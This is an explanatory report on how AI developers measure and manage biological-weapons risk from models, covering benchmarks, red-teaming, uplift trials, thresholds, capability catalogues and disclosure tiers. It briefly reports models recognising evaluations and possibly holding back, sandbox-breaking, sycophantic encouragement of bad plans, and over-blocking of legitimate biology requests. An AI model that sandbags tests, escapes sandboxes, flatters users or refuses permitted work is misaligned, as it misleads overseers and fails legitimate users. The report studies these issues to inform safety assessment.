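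Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. In early 2023 models mostly scored below human experts on the public multiple-choice tests, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They then passed the experts and approached perfect scores, or *saturation*, on most of those tests, though not on the Virology Capabilities Test. But a benchmark loses its most valuable use well before saturation. A low score on a fair test of troubleshooting is good evidence that a model can't coach anyone through it. Once the model beats the experts, its developer can no longer make that argument, even if the model still gets 40 per cent of the questions wrong.

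### Expert red-teaming

In *red-teaming*, people act as attackers and try to get harmful help from a model, changing their approach as they go. It costs more than a benchmark because it requires finding and paying specialists, but it can reveal dangers that the benchmark's writers didn't think of.

A red team can test a model with its safeguards on, to see whether they hold, or off, to see what the model is capable of. The Frontier Model Forum says testers often measure biological capability after a model's main training but before the developer adds protections. Assessors should keep the two kinds of result separate. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the company's open-weight model refuses or deflects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests, averaged across many kinds of harm. That figure doesn't measure what the model could explain after someone downloads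 it and trains away the refusals.

Anthropic asked biology experts to use its Mythos model to draw up a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological agent. Hindustan Times reports that even the best plans were flawed, and that one evaluator found Mythos had suggested steps that would guarantee failure. The company's evaluators also found its models overconfident and too agreeable. When an expert proposed an unworkable idea, the model often encouraged it and elaborated on it.

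This is only partly reassuring, because a serious attacker could keep trying for months and might succeed where a red team with limited time failed. The exercise also couldn't measure uplift unless comparable experts attempted the same plan without the model. It is a poor guide to what novices could do, because experts ask better questions and catch some of the model's mistakes. The bioweapons historian Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. A novice might therefore fail with a plan that an expert could rescue.

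### Agent tasks

In an agent task, the model carries out a long piece of computer work by itself, and the tester checks the finished product. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) included short tasks in computational biology and longer ones in virology alongside its knowledge questions. A model that can complete such work might do part of an attacker's job, which is more worrying than being able to explain it. (Agents that run specialised biological tools need scoring methods of their own.)

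The tester still sees only the part of the pathway that takes place on a computer. In cybersecurity, a test on a computer can show directly whether a model finds real flaws. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, the model found 89.6 per cent of them again, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In biology, a design that looks right on a screen may not work, and testing a dangerous one in a laboratory could be reckless and illegal. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that biological capability is harder to observe and measure for similar reasons, and that the point at which a model becomes dangerous was better defined in cybersecurity.

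Agent tasks are especially sensitive to *elicitation*, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through instructions, tools and repeated attempts. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. When Zhang and colleagues tested four models on a hard virology design task, they ran each model ten times and counted a refusal as a score of zero. This is a sensible way to measure what an ordinary user would get, but it understates what the model can do, because a model that refuses hasn't attempted the task. A model that would score 80 whenever it tried, but refused half the time, would average 40.

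A newer difficulty is that models sometimes recognise a test. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, both released in November 2026, were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It also draws on monitoring during training, transcripts from inside the company, outside testing and attempts to inspect the models' internal workings. The finding covers the models' behaviour in general, and there is no report that either model held back in a biology test. But if a model did hold back, its score would show only the minimum it can do, so a developer couldn't use that score to show that a capability is absent.

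### Trials with people

An uplift trial gives the same task to people who have a model and people who don't, then compares their results. It is the only one of these methods that measures uplift directly. It is also slow and expensive, because the testers have to recruit enough participants, supervise them and mark their work.

Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 is typical of what a developer can do before a release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of key steps. In July 2025 the institute found no comparable trial from the six other developers it reviewed, although the Frontier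 Model Forum lists controlled studies that OpenAI and Meta published in 2024. Such a trial can show whether a model improves a written plan, but not whether the plan would work or its author could follow it.

Groups of this size also can't settle close cases. Suppose a developer treats a twofold uplift as a warning sign. Ten people with the internet average 30 points out of 100, ten people with the model average 57, and individual scores typically differ from their group's average by 15 points. The measured uplift is 1.9 times, just under the threshold, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 2.7. With a hundred people in each group, it would still run from about 1.7 to 2.1. Both intervals include 2, so neither result would justify a developer's claim that the uplift is below the threshold.

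#### On a computer

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger study on computer-based tasks, with 57 novices and eight sets of biology problems. Ten participants without science or engineering backgrounds alternated between working with and without language models. The other 47 had such backgrounds and could program, and each worked either with or without models on longer coding and design problems. Participants with models could use several leading systems from mid-2025 together, and participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

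On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet alone and 27.7 per cent with models. Experts without models scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with models beat novices without them on seven of the eight problem sets, and beat experts on three of the four where the two groups were compared. The comparison with experts may favour the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

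The study's main finding is that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to a little over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times as many correct answers, which is still a large effect.

The one exception was a virology design task, on which novices scored 58 per cent without models and 53 per cent with them. The researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of what a model could have added. If so, the result shows how much uplift depends on what people have without a model. However, the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for participants, so this result is less reliable than the others.

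The models alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49 per cent by itself, while novices with models scored 25 per cent. Most of the novices tried to check the models' answers, and some presumably replaced right answers with wrong ones. Ordinary users' lack of skill at getting good answers from models may therefore limit uplift for now. As people become more skilled, the risk could grow even if the models stayed the same.

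The study's summary says that 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards, but the full text says only that 89.6 per cent gave no indication of difficulty. This finding needs more caution than it has received, because the figure would include participants who never ran into a safeguard, or who did and didn't mention it.

#### In a laboratory

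Hong and colleagues tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models of the time, without the usual safety filters, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Graders didn't know which group had produced the results, and the researchers had registered their main measure of success before the work began.

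That measure was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five without them (6.6 per cent) completed it. Nine successes are too few to show whether the models made a difference. The confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

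After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any positive effect at 85.5 per cent. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models succeeded at 21 of them. These results are decent evidence that mid-2025 models gave modest help to people like the participants, and evidence against a huge effect.

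The largest difference in success rates was in cell culture, or keeping cells alive and growing, which 69 per cent managed with models and 55 per cent without. More than half of the novices could do this task without a model, so it wasn't the bottleneck. There was no clear gain on the tasks that stopped most people. Joe Torres, one of the study's senior authors, said the models often quickly produced plausible but wrong answers, according to Hindustan Times. Participants who used the models heavily did no better on cell culture than those who used them lightly, and 40 per cent never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

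The laboratory and computer studies appeared in the same month and used models of about the same age, yet the computer study found uplift of several times and the laboratory study perhaps 1.4 times. The difference in tasks probably explains most of this gap. A novice can score points on a written test by copying a model's answer, but still has to do laboratory work by hand. Assessors who treat a benchmark score as a measure of uplift, without evidence from physical work, are likely to overestimate what a novice can do.

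Treating the laboratory trial as lasting reassurance would also be a mistake. Hindustan Times reports that models have improved since mid-2025, and that four new frontier models with stronger biological abilities came out in the six months it took to publish the results. Torres said the new models seemed less prone to the plausible errors that had stopped his participants, and his group planned a follow-up trial for later in 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

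The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to find materials or connect the separate tasks into one project. But they couldn't study outside their sessions or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks. The trial didn't cover anything that comes after production. Transformer gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with a chemical agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had made the agent but hadn't worked out how to release it as planned, which kept the death toll far lower than it might have been.

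A bigger trial would narrow the uncertainty, but the number of participants needed soon becomes impractical. The invented threshold in the previous section was a rise from 2 to 10 per cent in the success rate of three-person groups at one difficult step. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise that large would need about 135 groups with the model and 135 without it. Roughly 800 people would each have to work for up to a year on a step that might be too dangerous to let them practise.

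### Acting without an answer

Testers *rule out* a capability when they show that a model doesn't have it, and *rule in* a capability when they show that the model has it. In many cases, the evidence is too weak to do either, and most leading models are now in this position on at least one biological threshold.

Quick tests are much better at showing that a model is below the threshold than that it has crossed it. If a model fails simple questions about a step, it is very unlikely to guide a novice through it, and the developer can stop testing that step. If the model passes, it might still be useless to a novice for the reasons seen in the laboratory trial. The developer then needs better evidence, which takes months to collect, while the release date may be only weeks away.

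When a developer can't show that a model is below a threshold, it usually applies the safeguards attached to that threshold, a step called *precautionary activation*. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after tests that included benchmarks, red-teaming, agent tasks and its own uplift trial. Anthropic later explained that it "could no longer confidently rule out", as scores improved, that its most advanced model could help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons. OpenAI made a similar decision that year for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. Google also added precautions in 2025, according to Hindustan Times.

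Safeguards can be worth applying before a developer is sure that a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose they would cost the developer and its legitimate users 10 million pounds a year, and would prevent an average of 500 million pounds of harm a year if the model had crossed it. The safeguards are then worth having if the chance that it has crossed is above 2 per cent, so a developer who is 90 per cent sure that the model is safe should still apply them. If they would prevent only 50 million pounds of harm a year, the break-even chance would be 20 per cent, and the same developer should not apply them. Nobody knows the real figures, but the first case seems closer to the truth for catastrophic harms.

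Better evidence can arrive late, as it did for Opus 4. The laboratory trial, in which Opus 4 was one of the available models, began about a month after Anthropic activated the safeguards. The results were published nine months after activation, and by then newer models had replaced Opus 4. Even in May 2025, the results wouldn't have settled the matter, since an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is consistent with both no help and a good deal of help. Waiting for proof would have meant releasing the model without the extra protection and learning very little.

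Precaution also restricts honest biologists, as Fable's redirected requests show. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than its predecessor in early testing, and Anthropic says the protection is equally strong. If that is true, many of the earlier blocks did not improve safety. A developer that is uncertain can start with broad restrictions and narrow them as it learns what to block, provided it keeps investigating.

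Once safeguards are in place, a developer may not keep testing whether the model has crossed the threshold, because it has little commercial reason to pay for a long trial that might only confirm that the safeguards were needed. People can also easily mistake the decision to activate safeguards as a precaution for a finding about the model. Anthropic applied its safeguards to Opus 4, but that decision doesn't establish that the model can help a novice make a weapon.

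### The upper threshold in 2026

Anthropic has one threshold for known weapons, CB-1, and another for novel weapons, CB-2. It already treats several Claude models as having the CB-1 capability, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. Attention has since moved to CB-2, and the open question for these models is whether they can replace or meaningfully speed up rare experts.

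Help for the world's leading specialists is harder to test than help for novices, because a tester can recruit 153 novices but not 153 such specialists, and because the task is by definition something nobody has done before. MCNAIR found that the newest automated test Anthropic used for CB-2, a sequence-design task, dated from the Opus 4.8 system card of May 28, 2026. At least two stronger models had come out between then and MCNAIR's review of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September.

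In trials, Anthropic found that its Opus and Mythos models helped biologists with doctorates work much faster and write better laboratory plans than the internet alone did, Hindustan Times reports. Yet every plan contained critical errors that would have made it fail. The result shows substantial uplift when measured by the average quality of the plans, but none when measured by whether any plan would work. The second measure could change suddenly when a model stops making the last serious error.

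Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic now puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on judging overall risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the evaluation results for Claude Mythos Preview.

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but the *Claude Fable 5* system card calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The card adds that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The decision would have been even closer under the threshold's earlier "significantly help" wording, which Anthropic had replaced two weeks before.

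The most recent judgement concerns Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on the November 2026 system card, quotes the results of an exercise in which people worked with the model on two research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days. Their estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, was 8.4 days. Of the 16 participants in each scenario, 13 in the virus scenario and 14 in the rare earths scenario said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model.

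Those figures suggest rapid progress, but they are opinions about what would have happened without the model, and they were not checked against a comparison group. People aren't very good at judging how much difference a model makes. In the laboratory trial, participants with models came to think less of them over the eight weeks, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

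In the same exercise, however, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging whether an idea was new and which technical details mattered. These are the skills a team would want from one of the world's leading specialists. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed CB-2, and thezvi agrees.

He complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed the answer, such as whether 30 days would be enough if 15 isn't, or whether a feasibility score of 6 would be. Anthropic has reasons not to let one number decide the matter, but a number could still be useful. Before the next round of testing, Anthropic could publish a score at which it would either apply the CB-2 safeguards as a precaution or explain in detail why it hadn't.

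## Listing dual-use capabilities and pathways

Assessors who start with a list hope to find dangers that the thresholds don't cover. They choose what counts as one entry and gather entries from published research and experts. They then match each entry with the people who might misuse it and the stages of an attack where it would help, and eventually decide to stop.

The type of entry determines what a list can contain. Suppose a model becomes very good at working out why experiments fail. On a list of pathogens, this skill either has no place or belongs beside every name. On a list of dangerous experiments, it helps with several entries. On a list of AI capabilities, it is a single entry, and on a list of pathways, it is one step in dozens of them.

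### From named pathogens to kinds of effect

Biologists debated which dual-use capabilities to list long before chatbots became a concern. In 2004, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, named seven "experiments of concern" in a report known as the Fink report. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) describes the seven as experimental outcomes, or what a study might produce, which a university can ask about before the work starts. Jonathan Tucker, a biosecurity scholar, later proposed a broader scheme with four kinds of misuse. One covers applications that undermine international legal norms, so the scheme can include misuse that would never cause an outbreak.

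The Lemon-Relman report, published by the National Academies in 2006 and named after the panel's two chairs, argued against relying on named agents. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) quotes its warning about "the limitations inherent in any agent-specific threat list". The panel wanted governments to look instead at the properties that make a pathogen or toxin dangerous, and at how new technology could change those properties. Modern biotechnology often uses parts of organisms to confer new traits, so a list of whole organisms can miss a dangerous trait that appears outside the listed organisms. The 2024 paper also recounts an argument from evolution. Natural selection has not produced every possible harmful agent, so a list of agents found in nature is a poor guide to what someone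 might engineer.

Later critics called pathogen lists "both too specific and too ambiguous" for many of their uses. A list can be too specific because naming an organism excludes anything that behaves the same way under another name, and too ambiguous because the name doesn't settle how much of the organism must be present before the rule applies.

Lists of named organisms still work well for some jobs. A customs officer can check a parcel for a listed organism but not for "a worrying property". Pannu and colleagues accept such lists for controlling access to whole organisms, for example in export controls. The lists are much less suitable for testing an AI model, because a developer could train the model to refuse every question that mentions a listed pathogen. The model would then do well on a test built from the list while keeping all its general skill in biology.

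US research policy has moved partway toward what the 2006 panel wanted. The policy that the White House issued in May 2024, whose legal force may have changed since, gives its highest priority to experiments that could increase a pathogen's potential to cause a pandemic, regardless of which pathogen the researchers start with. The government's biosecurity advisory board also stressed risky characteristics over specific pathogens and methods. US policy still uses lists of named agents alongside these effect-based categories.

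A 2018 National Academies report on synthetic biology described capabilities that an attacker might want and, unlike earlier lists, named the bottlenecks or barriers to each one. The version that Pannu and colleagues reproduce has 11 capabilities and 21 barriers, some of which appear more than once. Naming the barriers is useful because it gives assessors a reason to return to each entry every year and check whether its barriers have become lower.

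### Turning research categories into AI capabilities

Pannu and colleagues based their catalogue of AI capabilities on seven categories already in US policy on dual-use research. These differ from the seven in the Fink report. Broadly, they cover work that makes an agent more harmful, helps it overcome immunity or treatment, makes it more stable or easier to spread, changes which species or people it affects, or brings back an extinct agent.

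For each category, they asked how an AI system might make that kind of work easier. Their answers fall into a few broad types, such as designing a property, producing the data needed to train a model that could design it, and helping with laboratory work or carrying it out. The 2024 version lists 19 examples across the seven categories. One category has six examples and another has one, but these counts reflect how finely the researchers divided each category more than how dangerous it is.

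The entries also range from existing capabilities to speculative ones. When the journal version appeared in 2025, Pannu and colleagues considered only one of their examples fully realised and scientifically validated, and others were still under development. A catalogue should record the status of each entry, because an assessor would test for an existing capability but only watch for a speculative one.

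The next step is to turn each capability into a test suited to the system. A language model can answer a bank of questions, while a biological AI tool may need a computational task. Because testing a dangerous design in a laboratory could cause an accident, the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations, which measure the same skill on something safer. For example, if a category concerns a property X, the capability might be "predicts which changes affect X", and the proxy test would measure whether the tool predicts X in a harmless system better than existing methods do.

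This method lets assessors build on the years biologists have spent deciding which research deserves concern, but it also carries over gaps in the research categories. Those categories exist to help institutions oversee laboratories, so they describe changes to a biological agent. They don't cover raising money, obtaining equipment or avoiding detection, although a language model might help with any of these. Pannu and colleagues add that categories written before recent AI are unlikely to capture the new risks from combining several AI capabilities. They would judge the danger of each capability by what it could do together with other technologies. An assessor therefore has to revisit earlier entries, because a later one may change their significance.

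The list can include more than capabilities. The international standard cited in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines a *risk source* as anything that could give rise to risk, alone or in combination. For an AI system, this includes its *propensities*, such as a tendency to make things up, and its *affordances*, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do, such as running other software. The paper finds that developers give less systematic attention to affordances and to the setting in which people use a model. A list of a model's own capabilities would not distinguish a copy given access to laboratory software from one without it.

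### Adding actors and stages

Assessors can turn a list of capabilities into a grid by also recording who would benefit from each one, and when. The SafeWork-F1 framework, which Shanghai AI Lab and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI released in 2025, analyses risks along three dimensions: *deployment environment*, *threat source* and *enabling capability*. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the framework to 18 language models across seven areas of risk, including biology.

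The biology grid has four kinds of actor: novices with only basic facilities at home, highly skilled individuals, groups with tens of researchers, and groups with hundreds. The laboratory lists them under "environment", which is confusing because the word would normally refer to the setting in which people use the model. It lists three scenarios under "threat source": AI makes known agents easier to obtain, makes existing agents more harmful, or speeds up the development of new ones. It divides the pathway into six stages, from the first idea to the period after release, while Walsh divides it into five. Anyone merging the two catalogues would have to reconcile both the stages and the actors.

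Unlike a simple list, the grid can show which actors would gain from which capability. Shanghai AI Lab used earlier expert judgements for this. The experts expected help with troubleshooting to matter most to novices, skilled individuals and the smaller groups, and expert-level scientific knowledge to matter most to everyone except novices. A developer worried mainly about novices would therefore look first at troubleshooting. Entries in a grid can look like findings, but these were hypotheses, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later found that the models of mid-2025 gave novices at most modest help.

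The biology grid also leaves out two of the actors that Chan and colleagues distinguish: insiders at legitimate laboratories, and state programmes with world-class scientists.

Shanghai AI Lab tested two AI capabilities, scientific knowledge and troubleshooting. It named three more that might matter a great deal, including autonomous biological research, but left them out because no standard benchmarks existed. A full grid of five capabilities, four actors, three scenarios and six stages would have 360 cells. The tests cover about 32, or 9 per cent, if each capability counts only for the scenarios and stages the lab mainly links it to. Many of the remaining cells may be unimportant, but nobody can tell which from the test scores.

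Still, the laboratory deserves credit for letting readers work this out. A framework that sets thresholds only for measurable dangers, as OpenAI's does, would leave out those three capabilities, whereas a catalogue can include them and mark them as untested. That alone makes a list worth having, even when the team can't examine everything on it.

### How large the catalogue becomes

The number of cells in a grid is easy to underestimate because it is the product of the number of categories in each dimension. In this invented example, a team distinguishes 4 types of actor, 6 stages and 10 capabilities, which makes 240 cells. If an expert needs two days to read the evidence on a cell, consult a colleague and write a justified entry, the grid takes 480 expert-days for each model. The team of six specialists from the earlier sections would need 16 weeks, and they have four. Even at half a day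 per cell, filling the grid would take all 120 of their person-days and leave no time for testing.

The total covers only the model on its own. If users could connect it to any combination of five specialised tools, there would be 32 possible set-ups, including the model alone, and the grid would grow to 7,680 cells. At two days per cell, the same six people would need more than ten years.

No sensible team would assess every cell separately, because one troubleshooting test can inform the entries for all four actors, and some cells contain almost nothing to assess. If each capability matters at only two stages, the original grid shrinks to 80 cells and 160 expert-days. That is still too much for four weeks, but a team could realistically ask for the extra time. The risk is that somebody has to declare the other 160 cells unimportant before examining them. A team that prunes its grid should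 record each deleted cell and a one-line reason, so that later readers can challenge the decision.

A catalogue of individual tools would also be very large. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and selected 57 of the most advanced, about 5 per cent, for detailed assessment. The 1,107 tools form more than 600,000 possible pairs, too many to check one by one. Starting with the tools that are easiest to obtain wouldn't solve the problem, because the analysis found no correlation between a tool's misuse potential and its accessibility.

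In the 2024 version of their paper, Pannu and colleagues called testing for every possible accident or misdeed "an infeasibly large challenge", and added that the benefits would not justify the loss of scientific knowledge and preparedness for disease. In the journal version, they call it only a significant challenge. The softer wording is probably fairer. It is feasible to list a wide range of possibilities in general terms, even though testing for all of them is not, and neither version shows that a broad list is useless as a starting point.

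### Whether a list can be complete

No team can prove that its catalogue contains every way of misusing biology, because there is no master list to compare it with. At best, a grid can have an entry for every combination of the actors, stages and capabilities it lists, which is easy to mistake for covering every kind of misuse. The 240-cell grid, for example, could have every cell filled and still lack a row for insiders.

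A team's claim to have covered 95 per cent of a catalogue is weak when the team wrote the catalogue. Teams often stop looking for entries when new sources add little or nothing. If the first ten expert interviews produce 60 new entries, the next ten produce 15 and the last ten produce 2, further interviews are probably a poor use of time. But this pattern shows only that these experts have run out of ideas. Thirty virologists might all fail to mention how an attacker would raise money. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites a risk management standard under which assessors should give due recognition to human and organisational factors, which technical specialists may well overlook.

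A better check is to have two teams build lists independently. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose team A finds 80 pathways and team B finds 60, and 40 appear on both lists. Team A has found 40 of team B's 60, or two-thirds. If it found the same share of all pathways, the true total is about 120. The two teams have found 100 between them, so about 20 are missing.

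The calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that all pathways are equally easy to find. Neither assumption will hold in practice. Both teams will have read the same papers, so their lists will overlap more and the estimated total will be too low, which is why the result is best treated as a minimum. A developer would still learn much more from a minimum of 20 missing pathways than from a claim that the assessment was comprehensive, and could infer from a small overlap that the search had barely begun.

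Assessors can also check how well old lists accommodate later developments. The US research categories do quite well on this test. Pannu and colleagues found AI examples for all seven, although the policy was written with laboratory experiments in mind. But they started from those categories and looked for examples that fitted them, which was bound to favour the old list. A fairer test would collect new capabilities first and then count how many fit none of the categories.

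Developers can also look for gaps deliberately. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises one developer for having no procedure to identify new areas of risk, or new routes to harm within known areas, before it releases a model. The developer's framework required red-teaming by human experts only after a model had passed a capability threshold, and not to find unknown risks. The developer was therefore likely to discover a new kind of risk only in a model that had already passed the threshold for a known one.

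### How lists age

A list of tools goes out of date faster than a list of capabilities, because several new tools may share one capability, and categories of effect last longest. Chan and colleagues report that developers released almost as many AI-enabled biological tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined, so a complete list of tools from those four years would have covered only slightly more than half of the six-year total. A category broad enough never to go out of date, however, may be too general for a tester to use. A practical catalogue needs stable headings with details beneath them that the team expects to replace.

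Entries can also become wrong as AI capabilities change. Walsh compares each misuse scenario with a version in which the attacker uses AI. In 2024 he assumed that both versions would have the same steps, because AI tools were not yet mature enough to replace a step reliably. That assumption was reasonable when language models mostly answered questions, but it is harder to make about agents that can operate specialised software by themselves. If an agent can merge two steps or make one unnecessary, a catalogue arranged by step will contain entries for work that an attacker no longer has to do. Walsh warns that a fixed chain of steps can oversimplify a scenario, and that real scenarios may not include every step.

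The dimensions of the grid can change too. Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, adapted the successor to SafeWork-F1 for models whose weights anyone can download. They kept the environment, threat source and capability, and added *societal resilience*, which is how well a society can withstand and recover from harm. Three levels of resilience would expand the invented grid from 240 cells to 720. Open weights also make the environment harder to describe. A developer that controls access can at least list the settings it allows, but users with the weights can modify the model and run it anywhere without the developer's knowledge.

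Tse and colleagues say their list of risks reflects current evidence and that they will update it. They leave out two broad kinds of risk, loss of control and systemic risks, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes these worse, and they will add them if such evidence appears. This is a good way to record an omission because readers can see what would reverse the decision.

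To stay current, a catalogue needs scheduled reviews as well as reviews prompted by changes in the model. Shanghai AI Lab stopped accepting new models for its assessment on July 10, 2025, and warned in the same report that its conclusions could become obsolete within months. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the example of a model that can suddenly take in much more text at once, which may let it learn from material it never saw in training. Several entries in the catalogue could then need a new assessment, even if the list of capabilities stays the same.

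### Who may see the catalogue

Defenders can use a thorough catalogue of dual-use capabilities and pathways to decide where to look, and an attacker could use it the same way. It is an information hazard even if every fact in it is already public, because its compilers have found and sorted the facts and discarded the dead ends. The headings are usually harmless, but as the entries become more specific, they become both more dangerous and more useful to testers.

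Secrecy was already making it hard for outsiders to judge AI developers' biological assessments in early 2024. Pannu and colleagues looked at what 12 developers had made public about their assessments by that March. Two had published a detailed approach, four had made brief statements, and six had published nothing. Even the two most open companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, kept their specific questions or tasks private. Some of this caution was justified, but it left outsiders unable to tell whether a company had a sensitive catalogue or none at all.

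The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes three levels of disclosure. By default, information should be shared with a wider audience only when there is high confidence that doing so won't create hazards, including *attention hazards*, which arise when a report draws people's notice to a possible misuse.

| Tier | Who may see it | What it contains |
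|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific field, general methods, participants' backgrounds, results on public benchmarks and limitations; usually also the models tested, sample tasks, method of analysis and main findings |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and trusted researchers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, and how testers enhanced the model's performance |
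| 3 | Those responsible for safeguards or for whom the information bears on a decision, such as the developer and relevant government agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data and private datasets |

The Forum wrote these tiers for test reports, but they also suit catalogues fairly well. The team with the 240-cell grid could publish its actor types, a general description of its stages, the number of cells it examined and its reasons for stopping. The written entries resemble full threat models, so they would go to trusted networks. A note that a particular model has an exploitable weakness in a particular cell would stay with the people who can fix it. They could share it more widely after fixing the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months.

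For threats of very high magnitude, the Frontier Model Forum wants full threat models to remain mostly private, even within trusted networks. That is hard to dispute on security grounds, but it means that the fewest people check the entries where a mistake would do the most harm. The two-team method could help. A vetted outside group could build its own list from the public headings, and one trusted person could compare it with the developer's. The developer would learn roughly how much it had missed without showing its catalogue to the outside group. More ambitiously, Pannu and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider creating private, secure infrastructure for developers to share their evaluations with each other and with their governments.

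Many items can move between tiers depending on what the test finds. For example, a developer would normally name the model it tested, but should withhold the name if the results reveal an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase the risk. If the model is already public, the Forum would still allow the name, so that outside experts can help reduce the danger. But if a company always publishes reassuring details and withholds worrying ones, readers, including attackers, will learn to treat missing details as a sign of bad results. A company could reduce this problem by publishing the same limited set of details every time, though it would then disclose less about its safe models.

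Experts also disagree about where some items belong. Many of those the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish how they had enhanced a model's performance for a test, but there wasn't enough agreement to put this in the public tier. The Forum suggests publishing less specific information instead, such as the number of hours the testers spent.

Some experts want more openness about everything when a developer claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous capability, because the claim needs outside review and the test has apparently found nothing for an attacker to exploit. This argument is strong for the model under test but weaker for a catalogue that will outlast it, because a detailed public account of what this year's model can't do would also be a list of things for attackers to try on next year's model.

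## Scoring and ranking what has been listed

A team with a catalogue of several hundred tools can't examine them all closely, so it needs a rule for deciding which to examine first. It rates each tool on a few scales, combines the ratings, sorts the results into bands and assigns an action to each band. The team's choices at each step can move a tool up or down the list.

### From ratings to bands

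The scales usually cover what a tool could do and who could use it. *Misuse potential* is how much the tool could contribute to harm, *maturity* is how well it works in practice, and *availability* is how easily someone could get it. A fourth scale covers the skill required, which assessors can reverse and call *ease of use* so that a higher number means more concern on every scale.

In this invented example, a team rates three tools from 1 to 5.

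| Tool | Misuse potential | Maturity | Availability | Ease of use | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 20 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.0 | 240 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 125 |

Averaging the ratings gives B and C the same score, although C could contribute almost nothing to harm. Multiplying them separates B from C, but C still scores six times as high as A, which could do the most damage in expert hands. Neither rule makes sense here, because ease of access matters only if a tool can do something dangerous. A better rule would drop every tool with a misuse potential of 1 or 2 and rank the rest on the other scales. The team could also ask an expert to review any tool with a misuse potential of 5, to avoid overlooking A just because few people can use it yet.

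The arithmetic also assumes that the steps on a scale are equal. A rating of 4 means more concern than a 3, but nobody has shown that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. Chan and colleagues avoid the arithmetic and instead place capabilities in tiers by judging how capability, accessibility and possible consequences interact. They call the tiers a heuristic for coordinating policy, not a validated scoring system, and point out that the same capability may belong in different tiers in different settings.

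### The Global Risk Index

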